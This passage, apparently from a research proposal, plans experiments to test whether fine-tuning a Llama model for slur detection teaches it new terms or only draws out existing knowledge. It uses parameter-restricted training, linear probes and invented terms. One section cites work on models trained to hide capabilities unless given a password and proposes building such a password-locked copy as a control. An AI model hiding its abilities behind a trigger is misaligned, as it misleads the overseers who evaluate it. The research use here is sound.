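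LoRA at its usual size trains too many parameters for this test. It trains tens of millions, while 5,100 yes-or-no labels contain at most 5,100 bits, or about 0.0001 bits per parameter. The researchers would need to repeat label-only training with perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 parameters. If Llama's performance on the gap terms recovers with as few parameters as on the shared terms, the knowledge was probably latent. The invented terms should take more parameters, although a few thousand might still be enough to memorize 50 arbitrary words.

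Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a related measure, the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. For local terms, a glossary in the prompt is one such short program. Fifty entries of 100 bytes each take up 5 kilobytes before compression, so by this measure Llama can't be much more than 5 kilobytes behind Breeze 2, provided that it can use the glossary. That shows how little information is missing, but not how many labelled examples it takes to supply it, which is what the weak claim is about.

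### Checking the methods on knowledge that is really there

These methods need a test case in which the right answer is known. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation techniques on language models they had trained to hide capabilities unless given a password. A similar model would be a good control here. The researchers could teach a copy of Llama half of the invented terms, then train it to answer as if it had never seen them unless the prompt contains a password.

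They would run the quiz, the EDL measurement and the restricted training on this copy without the password. If a method classes the hidden terms as unknown, it can't be trusted to show that Llama lacks the gap terms. Finding them would make the method more credible, but it could still fail on real slang, because deliberately hidden knowledge may be complete and well organised, whereas a few forum posts probably leave only weak, scattered associations.

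A base model's internal representations could provide another check. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied whether language models can tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Probes on the models' representations separated the two well, but the models' own answers did not. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages, in the same direction as a probe trained on the base model's representations of news.

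The labels had apparently taught the model to use a distinction it already represented, even where that distinction was misleading. The same comparison would work for slurs. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers would train a linear probe on Llama's representations of the labelled examples and record its predictions on the test sentences. If the fine-tuned classifier makes mostly the same mistakes as the probe, fine-tuning has probably just taught the model to use distinctions it already represented. If the classifier gets allusions right where the probe is at chance, the model's representations have probably improved. A linear probe can miss information, so this evidence would be stronger combined with the EDL curves.

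Laubrock found that training on correct labels from one kind of text made the answers worse on another, so a classifier trained on forum insults might do worse on text-message scams even if it has learned every term. The experiment should include test texts of kinds absent from the training data and report those results separately.

### What would remain uncertain

Only the invented terms are certain to be new to the model, but they lack a real slur's connections to a society's history, jokes and politics. The model's training data may cover some of that background even if it never includes the slur, which could make real terms easier to learn than invented ones. Real terms could also be harder to learn, because their meaning shifts with the speaker and the setting, while "tamro" has one definition. If the gap terms and the invented terms gave opposite results, the gap terms would be the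 better guide for a developer, though the invented terms would be better evidence of what fine-tuning can do in principle.

Failure would also be harder to interpret than success. If every classifier failed at 64 examples per term, some might still succeed with 1,000 examples, a better learning rate, or more passes over the data. The experiment could then support the strong claim only for training sets of about the size it tested, though that is the size most local developers can afford.
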